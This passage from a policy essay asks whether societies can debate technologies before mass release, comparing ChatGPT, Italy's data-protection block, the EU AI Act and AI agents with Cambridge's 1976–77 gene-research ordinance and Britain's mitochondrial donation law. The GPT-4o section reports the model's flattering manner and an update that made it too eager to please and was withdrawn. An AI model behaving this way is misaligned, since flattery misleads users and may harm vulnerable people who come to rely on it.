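However, OpenAI could have started a debate without a general release. It could have capped the preview at 100,000 people, the highest number in the office bet, and kept everyone else on a waiting list while outsiders examined the results. Journalists and legislators would still have seen what the system could do. Fewer users would have found fewer faults, and a competitor might have released its own chatbot first, but withdrawing the product would have inconvenienced 100,000 people instead of many millions.

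### Designs other than the chatbot

Almost nobody debated whether AI should take the form of a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues argue that choosing this form was a decision about values as well as convenience. Many earlier AI systems did one job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A chatbot accepts almost any request and usually gives a single fluent answer, while a search engine shows several sources that may disagree. Users may not notice what the chatbot's answer leaves out, and the conversational style discourages them from disputing it.

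The paper describes several alternatives:

- Tools without conversation, in which people move sliders, edit rules or run simulations and watch how the output changes.
- Separate components with defined inputs and outputs, which a hospital or school could inspect and replace without changing everything else.
- Chatbots that offer several answers to a disputed question, with their sources.

Governments could encourage such designs through what they buy. Ghosh and colleagues also call for public investment in computing that does not depend on a few companies.

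Some of the harms in the paper have little to do with conversation. Websites that turn a photograph into a fake nude need only an upload button, and data centres use electricity whatever form the product takes. The paper partly allows for this by separating harms caused by the model, the interface and the wider system. It also acknowledges that the long-term effects of chatbots still need to be studied, and that conversation helps some disabled people and language learners.

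AI chatbots probably spread so fast because people could use them through ordinary conversation. Few people without programming skills had used the same kind of model when it was offered as a service for developers. Specialised tools would have spread more slowly, leaving more time for public decisions but denying many people something they found useful.

Ghosh and colleagues call the dominance of chatbots "neither inevitable nor irreversible". The large companies already sell some alternatives, such as Google's NotebookLM, which organises its answers around documents the user provides. Local communities can sometimes refuse the data centres that chatbots depend on. Google paused a $200 million data centre in Santiago, Chile, after objections from residents and a legal challenge over fears for the city's water supply.

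### Italy's block of spring 2023

Italy was the first test of whether a democracy could still refuse ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. He used an emergency power to act alone, and the authority ratified the order on 8 April, as the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* records.

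The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. According to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age filter, although OpenAI intended the service for people aged 13 and over. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that OpenAI had 20 days to respond but blocked Italian users itself. The Decoder (2023) reported that Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

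On 12 April the Garante published its terms in a notice titled *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, ask Italians to declare that they were over 18, and let people object to the use of their data for training. People who had never used ChatGPT also gained the right to have false statements about them corrected or erased. OpenAI had until 15 May to start a publicity campaign and until 30 September to introduce an age check that would exclude children under 13 and older minors without a parent's consent. According to Fortune (2023), service resumed on 28 April, about four weeks after it had stopped.

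Several economists used Italy's block on ChatGPT to measure how much people already depended on it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches and network data also showed more Italians using tools to bypass internet restrictions.

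A fall of half is too large to accept without question. If half of Italy's programmers used ChatGPT, all of them would have had to stop working to cause a fall that large. GitHub Copilot, another AI tool many programmers used, also remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people lost time finding ways round the block, which may explain part of the fall. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an immediate drop of only 8.7%, though its method may understate the effect because some Italians kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks.

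In a later paper with more programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. The paper also quotes programmers who complained, only four months after the launch, of losing an "essential part" of their daily routine. Together, the studies suggest that the block caused a brief disruption and no measurable lasting loss.

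In the spring of 2023, Italy could therefore still refuse the technology with little loss to itself, and probably to OpenAI. The company later said that a fine of €15 million was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Italy had a law that allowed it to act, and the company complied at once. But the Garante could consider only questions about data, not whether chatbots would harm education or employment. One official made the decision in an emergency, without the involvement of the Italian public.

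The legal case that followed showed that the same law was weak over a longer period. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and a Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 after considering only the first.

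The court overturned the Italian penalty against OpenAI on grounds of jurisdiction. Under European data protection law, a company with its main European office in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, but it registered an Irish company on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's regulator became the lead authority in February 2024. The court thought the Italian case should have moved to Ireland at that point (PPC Land, 2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Italian decision had been the only final one of its kind in Europe, so more than three years after the launch, no such penalty remained in force.

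### The redrafting of the EU AI Act

The European Union was already writing a general law on AI when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with duties that depended on a system's intended use. The proposal would ban a few uses and strictly regulate others, including screening job applicants and marking exams. This approach did not suit a model that could do either of these tasks or write a poem, depending on what the user typed.

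National governments had noticed before ChatGPT that the EU's draft AI Act lacked rules for general-purpose models, but their common position of December 2022 left most of the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties directly on companies that develop these models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect young European AI companies, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise reached in December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

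ChatGPT's release probably improved the EU's AI Act. If the release had come two years later, the Act might have passed with few provisions on chatbots, and amending a law is harder than changing a draft. Members of the European Parliament could also try the product, which supports OpenAI's argument that release helps institutions decide.

But the Act accepted the general release of chatbots and set conditions for it. It also gave companies more time to comply for existing models than for new ones. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the deadline for models already on the market was August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported. The first of those rules will take effect five years after ChatGPT's launch.

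### School bans in 2023 and 2026

School districts could block ChatGPT on their networks without a new law. Los Angeles, the second-largest district in the United States, did so in December 2022, and New York City, the largest, followed in January 2023. New York officials were worried about cheating, wrong answers and the effect on learning. Students could still use ChatGPT at home or on their own phones.

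New York reversed its decision in May 2023. David Banks, who ran the city's schools, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led officials to overlook how AI might help students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where AI mattered. Los Angeles went further and introduced its own chatbot, Ed, in March 2024, but switched it off a few months later when the company that built it ran into financial trouble.

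Both districts returned to restrictions in September 2026. According to *Education Week*, New York announced a ban on generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A school district can evidently still reverse its policy on classroom use after nearly four years of mass use, but it has much less control over homework. Teachers can have students write essays by hand in class, but they cannot make home assignments work as they did before 2022.

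The districts had little evidence to guide the second decision. *Education Week* reported in November 2026 that Stanford researchers had reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

Collingridge's problem of ignorance persisted over time because few people had organised comparisons. In 2023, New York City could have allowed chatbots in some of its more than 1,500 schools and banned them in others for two years, then compared the results. Students' use at home would have blurred the comparison, but the city would still have learned more than it did by banning chatbots in all its schools and later allowing them in all.

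### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had a warm and often flattering manner. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which could be several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's size. Users organised petitions, threatened to cancel their subscriptions and filled the live chat with protests when Altman appeared on a podcast, but OpenAI withdrew the model.

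The protesters behaved like a political constituency, with a shared loss, a clear demand and a way to put pressure on the company. Many of GPT-4o's users organised themselves because they were attached to the product, whereas Uber had needed a button in its app to turn customers into campaigners. If a government had ordered the withdrawal, it would have faced the same protesters, probably backed by the company.

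Users' strong attachment to a product does not show that it is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please, and that November seven lawsuits in California alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or delusions. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and people who used chatbots most intensively for companionship had lower well-being. This correlation may arise simply because lonely people use chatbots more. But it is also possible that some of the people most harmed by a chatbot will defend it most strongly.

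In both protests, OpenAI had the power to refuse users' demands because GPT-4o ran on the company's own computers. OpenAI restored the model in August and removed it in February without needing anyone's permission. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, users could have kept their copies.

### Public opinion, election money and state laws

Most Americans still support regulating AI despite its wide use. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, a majority of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Ghosh and colleagues note that in Pew's surveys, even people who use AI often share these worries. As with TikTok, people may use AI while disliking its effects on society.

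More political money has gone to opposing AI regulation than to supporting it. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, raised more than $100 million for the 2026 elections. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. But the industry is divided. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation.

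Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to override them nationally. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A year later, according to *Transformer*, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none would have overridden stronger state laws.

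Adoption helped pay for this campaign, because investors value AI companies partly for their users. But adoption has not yet produced the kind of public support that defeated speed governors in Cincinnati. The AI industry's allies in the Senate could not keep a ban on state AI laws in a bill that had passed the House. Public opinion has done more to stop the industry's proposals than to produce new federal rules.

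### Personal agents as a new release

In 2026 companies began to release personal agents, which can act for their users as well as answer them. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its more expensive plans in September and opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December, *Fortune* reported. With access to a user's accounts, Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for each instruction. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's similar agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA.

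The release of Dots resembles that of ChatGPT, but the product is more consequential. The companies chose the dates, the prices and the order in which customers got access. OpenAI released Dots in steps, but it selected the first users by what they paid, which is a poor way to find out how agents affect people with less money or less technical skill. None of the steps included a decision by anyone outside the company.

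Agents also affect more people who haven't chosen to use them. A chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches the person who asked, whereas an agent can send a mistaken email to a stranger or cancel an order with a small shop. If many customers rely on agents, shops and public offices may redesign their services around agents, and people without them could find those services harder to use.

That has not happened yet on any large scale. Ten million people are less than 3% of the population of the United States and Canada. Leaded gasoline had a similarly small share of its market when the Surgeon General's conference met in 1925. Most people could still disconnect an agent from their accounts and go back to doing the same tasks themselves. A public decision on what agents may do would therefore be far less disruptive now than after several years of growth like ChatGPT's.

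### The slow-adoption objection

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to doubt that releasing a technology does much to limit later choices. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades, and distinguish inventing a method and building products on it from the slow work of reorganising firms, professions and laws around those products. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for so little time that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

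On this view, the number of weekly users greatly exaggerates lock-in, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week could give it up tomorrow. A hospital that has rebuilt its records, staffing and training around AI could not quit that quickly, but the rebuilding takes years, and the hospital's managers, regulators and insurers can object at each step.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep this argument while expecting AI to continue improving quickly. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. Even if AI finds new drugs faster, for example, those drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. They agree that slowing change can allow time to shape a technology, but they don't want institutions to use that time only to protect themselves.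 They suggest asking, for instance, whether drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

The objection is convincing where an institution stands between the technology and the people it affects. Courts, hospitals and schools can still set their own terms, as New York and Los Angeles did in 2026. The survey of working hours is old, and AI use at work has grown since, but few organisations have changed so much that they could not go back.

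This argument is less convincing about private life, where no institution had to approve a teenager's use of a chatbot for homework or an adult's reliance on GPT-4o for company. Even light use across a population can change what teachers assign or what employers expect. Ghosh and colleagues describe firms that reward staff for using AI as much as possible, whether or not it improves their work, so for some people adoption is no longer voluntary.

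Personal agents may also remove some of the delay that Kapoor and colleagues rely on. A person can have an agent work through their own email and bank accounts without waiting for their employer or bank to reorganise anything. Institutions can refuse agents access, but by then their customers and staff will already have begun using them.

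## Gene technologies debated before use: Cambridge, Massachusetts, and British mitochondrial donation

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended certain genetic experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until a board of residents had reviewed them. In February 2015 the British Parliament voted to allow a fertility treatment that no patient in the country had yet received. Unlike Australia's Parliament when it restricted social media, neither body had to take a product away from people already using it.

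### The scientists' pause and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to put such DNA into bacteria, which then copied it each time they divided. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a strain carrying a gene from a cancer virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

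In July 1974 a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments until the hazards were better understood. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments.

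The public had almost no part in this agreement. According to a participant's account in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), four non-scientists attended the meeting. Their job was to warn the researchers how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Many of the meeting's leaders returned to Asilomar 25 years later with historians, ethicists and officials, and concluded that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers limited it to questions of safety. This limit probably made agreement possible in four days. But the people who wanted to do the experiments had chosen which questions to discuss, and had left out whether anyone should eventually alter human genes.

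### The Cambridge review board

On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar agreement. They ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary laboratory where researchers follow good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. A P3 laboratory is kept at low air pressure so that air flows in, not out. A second scale, from EK1 to EK3, rated how thoroughly researchers had weakened the bacteria to stop them surviving outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only researchers who received NIH money.

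Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in an old biology building. Some of its scientists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called two public hearings. After the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium while a new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board finished its work.

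The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two more obvious designs. A board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have become a contest for the neutral votes. A board of biologists would have been no better, because the city had the problem only because biologists disagreed, and it would be extremely difficult to find any without a settled opinion. Sullivan also mentioned that trouble could arise if scientists with an interest in the experiments controlled them.

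Sullivan appointed nine residents, none of whom did genetic research. They included a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, a nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, and an infectious disease doctor. The city's health commissioner was the first chairman. By January 1977 the board had eight members, and the businessman, Daniel Hayes, was in charge. Sullivan picked people he knew of or had heard recommended, several of them with experience of city politics, rather than drawing members by lot as organisers of a citizens' assembly do.

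The board could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and demand reports from the universities' safety committees. It met for more than 100 hours over about four months. Members questioned scientists from both sides and visited laboratories. They also staged a mock trial in which supporters and opponents cross-examined each other while the board listened as a jury. Sullivan had asked only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, so the board mostly confined itself to safety, as the scientists at Asilomar had.

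In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal ones, without claiming to have settled the scientific dispute. The board argued in its report that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept the risk. The Harvard Crimson reported that Wald and Matthew Meselson, the head of Harvard's biochemistry department, praised the board's work. Wald had wanted to stop the research, so his approval is some evidence that the procedure persuaded people who disliked the result.

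### The 1977 ordinance and the biotechnology industry

On 7 February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into law. Vellucci first proposed banning the research completely. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's version, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research, and added rules of its own:

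- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its safety committee had to include a technician and at least one outside resident whom the city's health board had approved.
- P3 experiments required bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level.
- Institutions had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines, and to report unusual illnesses.
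- Nobody could do experiments that called for stronger containment than P3 with EK2.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

The fine was small for Harvard, but the power to close a laboratory was substantial. In case the board was wrong, the ordinance also adopted any later changes to the federal guidelines, although the city committee had to approve experiments that the NIH moved to a lower level of containment. As researchers gained experience and found no sign of the infections people had feared, the NIH relaxed its rules, and Cambridge could follow without starting again. This is close to what Collingridge meant by a decision that is easy to correct.

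The National Library of Medicine notes that Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate the research at their universities after Asilomar. Cambridge kept its oversight after the original dispute ended. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that the council revived the dormant review board in November 1980 to study commercial manufacturing. The city extended its rules to companies the following year. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, opened there in 1982, and hundreds of others followed. The law, as given in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), still requires everyone in the city to follow the NIH guidelines. When researchers began using the gene-editing method CRISPR, the city's committee already had a routine for reviewing it. Cambridge Day reported as many as two dozen CRISPR experiments in the city, three of them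 at private companies.

Early regulation does not appear to have driven the biotechnology industry away from Cambridge. People there sometimes credit the ordinance with attracting the industry, because companies knew the rules and had less reason to fear a sudden ban. That may be partly true, but Harvard and MIT would have drawn biotechnology firms to the city anyway.

### Britain's ban with a power to permit

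Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They carry 37 genes of their own, separate from the roughly 20,000 in the cell's nucleus, and children inherit them only from their mother. Faults in these genes can cause blindness, heart failure or early death. In a written statement in Hansard (2014), the British government estimated that one child in 6,500 is born with a serious disorder of this kind.

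Doctors at Newcastle wanted to give such children healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. In their method, pronuclear transfer, they fertilise the patient's egg and a donor's egg with sperm. For some hours afterwards, the genes from the egg and the sperm stay in two separate packages called pronuclei. The doctors remove both pronuclei from the donor's egg and replace them with those from the patient's egg. The child gets nuclear genes from the patient and the father, and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor, though a few of the patient's mitochondria usually come along with the pronuclei.

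British law made mitochondrial donation illegal as a treatment. Clinics could place only "permitted" eggs and embryos in a woman, and the definition excluded any with altered DNA. According to *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*, Parliament kept this ban when it revised the law in 2008 but allowed later regulations to widen the definition. Both houses would have to approve the regulations, which could cover only techniques to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Researchers in Newcastle had a licence for laboratory research by 2008 but did not publish their results with human embryos until 2010.

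Under this arrangement, the people who wanted the treatment needed Parliament to act. If Parliament had been too busy or too divided to vote, the treatment would have stayed illegal. Uber and OpenAI, by contrast, gained users every month that a legislature did nothing.

In November 2010 supporters asked the government to use its new power. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed British fertility clinics since the early 1990s, set up a scientific panel. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and each time found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, according to *Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015), a history by members of the Newcastle team. Such a finding is weak when nobody has yet tried the treatment, and it resembles the conclusion of the 1926 committee on leaded gasoline. But that committee's report left companies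 free to sell as much leaded gasoline as they liked, whereas the Newcastle clinic would still need a licence, as well as approval for each patient.

### The consultation of 2012 and 2013

The government also asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought. The HFEA worked with Sciencewise, a publicly funded body that organises discussions about science policy, and used five methods. The numbers below come from Watermeyer and Rowe's independent evaluation, *Evaluation of the project* (2013), and the results come from Humphris-Bach's account, *Public dialogue* (2015).

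| Method | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, each meeting twice | About 30 in each city | Broad support if the treatment was safe and regulated |
| Face-to-face survey with demographic quotas | 979 | Over half very or fairly positive |
| Open meetings in London and Manchester | 53 and 39 | Mostly in favour; one group felt strongly that there was a duty to use the treatment |
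| Interviews with people affected by the disease | 7 | Families should decide for themselves |
| Online questionnaire open to anyone | 1,836 | Slightly more against than for |

The HFEA told the government that there was general support for mitochondrial donation. BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report* recounts that critics quickly pointed out that the largest group consulted, the people who answered the questionnaire, had been against it. The HFEA was probably right to give that group less weight as a measure of public opinion, because anyone could fill in the questionnaire and people with strong religious or ethical objections had more reason to do so than people who knew nothing about the subject. The survey is better evidence of what the public thought, and the workshops are better evidence of what people think after they have learned about the subject. But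 none of these samples could show whether the objections were sound, since that does not depend on how many people share them.

Watermeyer and Rowe thought the workshops were highly successful but some survey questions lacked precision. They also reported that people in the Cardiff workshop doubted whether their views would make any difference. This doubt was reasonable, because the government was free to ignore the advice it had asked for, and nobody had announced beforehand what result would stop the plan.

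The government held a second consultation from February to May 2014, asking about the details of its draft regulations. According to the UK government (2014), four out of five of the 1,857 responses simply gave an opinion for or against the principle of mitochondrial donation, and the government kept its policy.

*Rendered invisible* argues that the major policy documents in this debate contained little about the women who would provide the eggs. These women take hormones and undergo a minor operation for someone else's benefit. In the first years of treatment, 25 donors went through this a total of 38 times and gave 736 eggs.

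Britain had held a much larger consultation ten years earlier, and it ended more bitterly. In 2003 the government sponsored "GM Nation?", a national debate on whether to grow genetically modified crops commercially. There were hundreds of local meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them never wanted such crops grown in Britain, though a separate representative survey found many more people undecided. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing modified beet and oilseed rape. It relied mainly on field trials, which had found that the beet and rape left less food for wildlife than ordinary crops did. Some participants concluded that ministers had ignored them, while others thought the debate had made ministers more cautious. The maize's manufacturer soon abandoned it, so British farmers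 grew none of these crops, but it is unclear how much the debate contributed to that outcome.

### From the votes of 2015 to the first births

The House of Commons approved the mitochondrial regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Three weeks later the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against an amendment that would have blocked them, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015). Members could accept or reject the regulations but could not change them. Critics complained that Parliament had rushed. Craven and colleagues replied that the debate had gone on for 17 years, counting from the first official report on the subject in 1998. They had an interest in saying so, but the sequence of reviews, consultations and votes supports their claim.

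The HFEA approved the technique for "cautious clinical use" in 2016 and licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017, according to BioNews, a British newsletter on fertility and genetics. Newcastle was still the only licensed clinic in 2025, Scientific American reported. An HFEA committee must also approve each patient, and can approve only those at very high risk of passing on a serious disease. By 1 July 2025 it had approved 35 patients (HFEA, 2025).

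McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, report that the committee had approved all 32 applications it had decided by the time of their study. The committee may never have seriously considered refusing, or the clinic may have applied only for women who clearly qualified, as a strict rule should encourage it to do. Doctors had referred 196 women to the programme, and the clinic had submitted applications for 36 of them.

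The companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025), reports outcomes for the first 25 women who had eggs collected. Doctors fertilised the eggs of 22 and carried out pronuclear transfer for 19. Eight women became pregnant. By the time of the paper, seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and the other was still pregnant.

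All eight children were healthy at birth. In five, a standard blood test detected none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, it made up 5%, 12% and 16% of the child's mitochondrial DNA, well below the level of about 60% above which doctors expect a higher risk of symptoms. One child later developed an irregular heartbeat and high levels of fat in the blood, which responded to treatment, and another had a mild form of epilepsy that stopped without treatment. McFarland and colleagues could not establish whether the procedure had caused either problem. IVF of any kind slightly raises the risk of heart defects, and the mother of the child with the irregular heartbeat had been seriously ill during the pregnancy.

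These results are encouraging but few. As with the 134 men in the 1926 lead study, finding no bad cases rules out only the higher failure rates. Seven pregnancies without dangerous levels of faulty DNA are still compatible with a failure rate of one in three.

Researchers tested 62 embryos that were unsuitable for treatment, and the patient's faulty DNA made up no more than 3.9% of the mitochondrial DNA in any of them. This makes the babies with 12% and 16% hard to explain. Doctors had not transferred an unusually large number of the mothers' mitochondria in those two cases, so the faulty DNA may have multiplied faster than the donor's. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expects that a baby will eventually be born with a harmful level. Hyslop and colleagues call the treatment a "risk reduction strategy" rather than a way to prevent the disease. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026), in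 *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, also find that recent data raise questions about its reliability.

The public heard about these outcomes late. *The Guardian* revealed in 2023 that a few children had been born, but the clinic gave few details until July 2025, a delay criticized in Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*. Some delay was reasonable because, with so few families, early reports could have identified the children. However, Parliament had permitted the treatment after an unusually open debate and then had little information about its progress for eight years.

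### Conditions that made prior debate possible

Both technologies were easy to stop at the start because very few organisations could supply them. Cambridge had only two universities to oversee, and P3 research required a special room that inspectors could visit. Britain had one team ready to offer pronuclear transfer. A licensed clinic that broke the law would have lost its livelihood, and it could not have gained thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

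Britain also had a regulator with more than 20 years' experience of fertility clinics, staff who understood embryology, and an existing licensing system. Cambridge had nothing comparable and had to create a board and then a permanent committee. It managed this in months partly because the NIH had already written most of the technical rules. If the city had needed to define a P3 laboratory itself, the moratorium would probably have lasted much longer.

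Neither technology had users to defend it yet, though people wanted both. The mitochondrial patients were a small and sympathetic group who spoke to journalists and Members of Parliament. In July 2014 Doug Turnbull, who led the Newcastle research, asked for a firm timetable because "we have patients waiting", according to Newcastle University (2014). If Parliament had refused, these families would have been bitterly disappointed, but no one would have lost a treatment they were already receiving.

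It also helped that each case required a specific decision. The Cambridge council had to decide whether to lift a moratorium, and Parliament had to decide whether to approve a set of regulations. People knew when the decision would come and what would be legal afterwards. A product that its developers improve every few weeks has no such decision point unless a law creates one.

These conditions are uncommon, and modified crops met only some of them. Several companies sold the seeds, European law limited what Britain could refuse, and farmers elsewhere were already growing the crops on millions of hectares.

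### The objection that waiting has victims

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the general case against prior debate in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop a technology should have to show that it will do serious harm. If governments base policy on the worst outcomes they can imagine, he says, they will also prevent the best ones. The people who would have benefited rarely complain, because they do not know what they have missed. Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is likely, immediate and irreversible.

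Cambridge's experience partly supports his argument. The escaped bacteria that residents feared never appeared, and much of the containment now looks excessive. Some scientists left for a time. Tom Maniatis and Lydia Villa-Komaroff moved their gene-cloning work from Harvard to Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. In 1978 a Harvard team travelled to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene, because federal rules required P4 containment for the work and Cambridge banned experiments at that level.

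Debate before use also tends to concentrate on the wrong risks. In Britain, much of it was about "designer babies" and "three-parent" families. Specialists now worry about the return of the mother's faulty mitochondria, a problem that became much clearer from laboratory studies published in 2016, after Parliament had voted. Early debate cannot solve this part of the Collingridge dilemma, because public discussion in 2013 could not have supplied that evidence. Licensing in stages helps, because the HFEA could consider the new studies before it let anyone be treated.

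The length of the delays is easier to establish than their cost.

| Decision | Period | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' pause | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Certain experiments worldwide |
| Cambridge moratorium | July 1976 to February 1977 | 7 months | P3 and P4 experiments in one city |
| British mitochondrial regulations | November 2010 to March 2015 | 4 years 4 months | All treatment in Britain |

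The seven-month pause in Cambridge probably did little to delay medical progress, since laboratories elsewhere could continue. The first drug made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, reached the American market in the early 1980s. Even if the worldwide pause had delayed it by the full seven months, most diabetics could have kept using insulin from pigs and cattle.

The British delay was longer, at four years and four months, but earlier approval would have helped very few of the children born with serious mitochondrial disease. With nearly 800,000 births a year, the government's estimate of one in 6,500 implies about 120 such children a year, or more than 500 during the period in the table. Many parents do not know they carry a fault until they have an affected child, and the clinic could treat only a few women at a time. From 2017 to mid-2025 the programme produced about one birth a year.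 At that pace, the delay meant four or five fewer births, and at three times that pace about 13.

Even these estimates may be too high, because the clinic was not ready in 2011. The Newcastle team published the main tests of its improved method in 2016, and a careful regulator would have waited for them regardless of what Parliament did. Measured from then, the delay was less than a year. Women with a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondria could already have their embryos tested instead, and Hyslop and colleagues report 18 births after such tests, more than twice as many as after pronuclear transfer. A woman who could not use testing could still have a healthy child from a donor's egg, but the child would not be genetically hers. If she wanted a genetically related child and became too old while waiting, she lost that chance permanently.

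Clinics in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece, where there was no such process, had produced babies with donated mitochondria before Newcastle reported any. According to BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*, clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine now advertise the technique to older women as an infertility treatment, for more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. A *Nature* investigation found no high-quality studies to justify this use. In a pilot study among infertile couples, one of six babies had 40% to 60% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA. The mothers in the study did not carry a mitochondrial disease, so this probably did not endanger the child, but the same result could have been serious for the child of a Newcastle patient.

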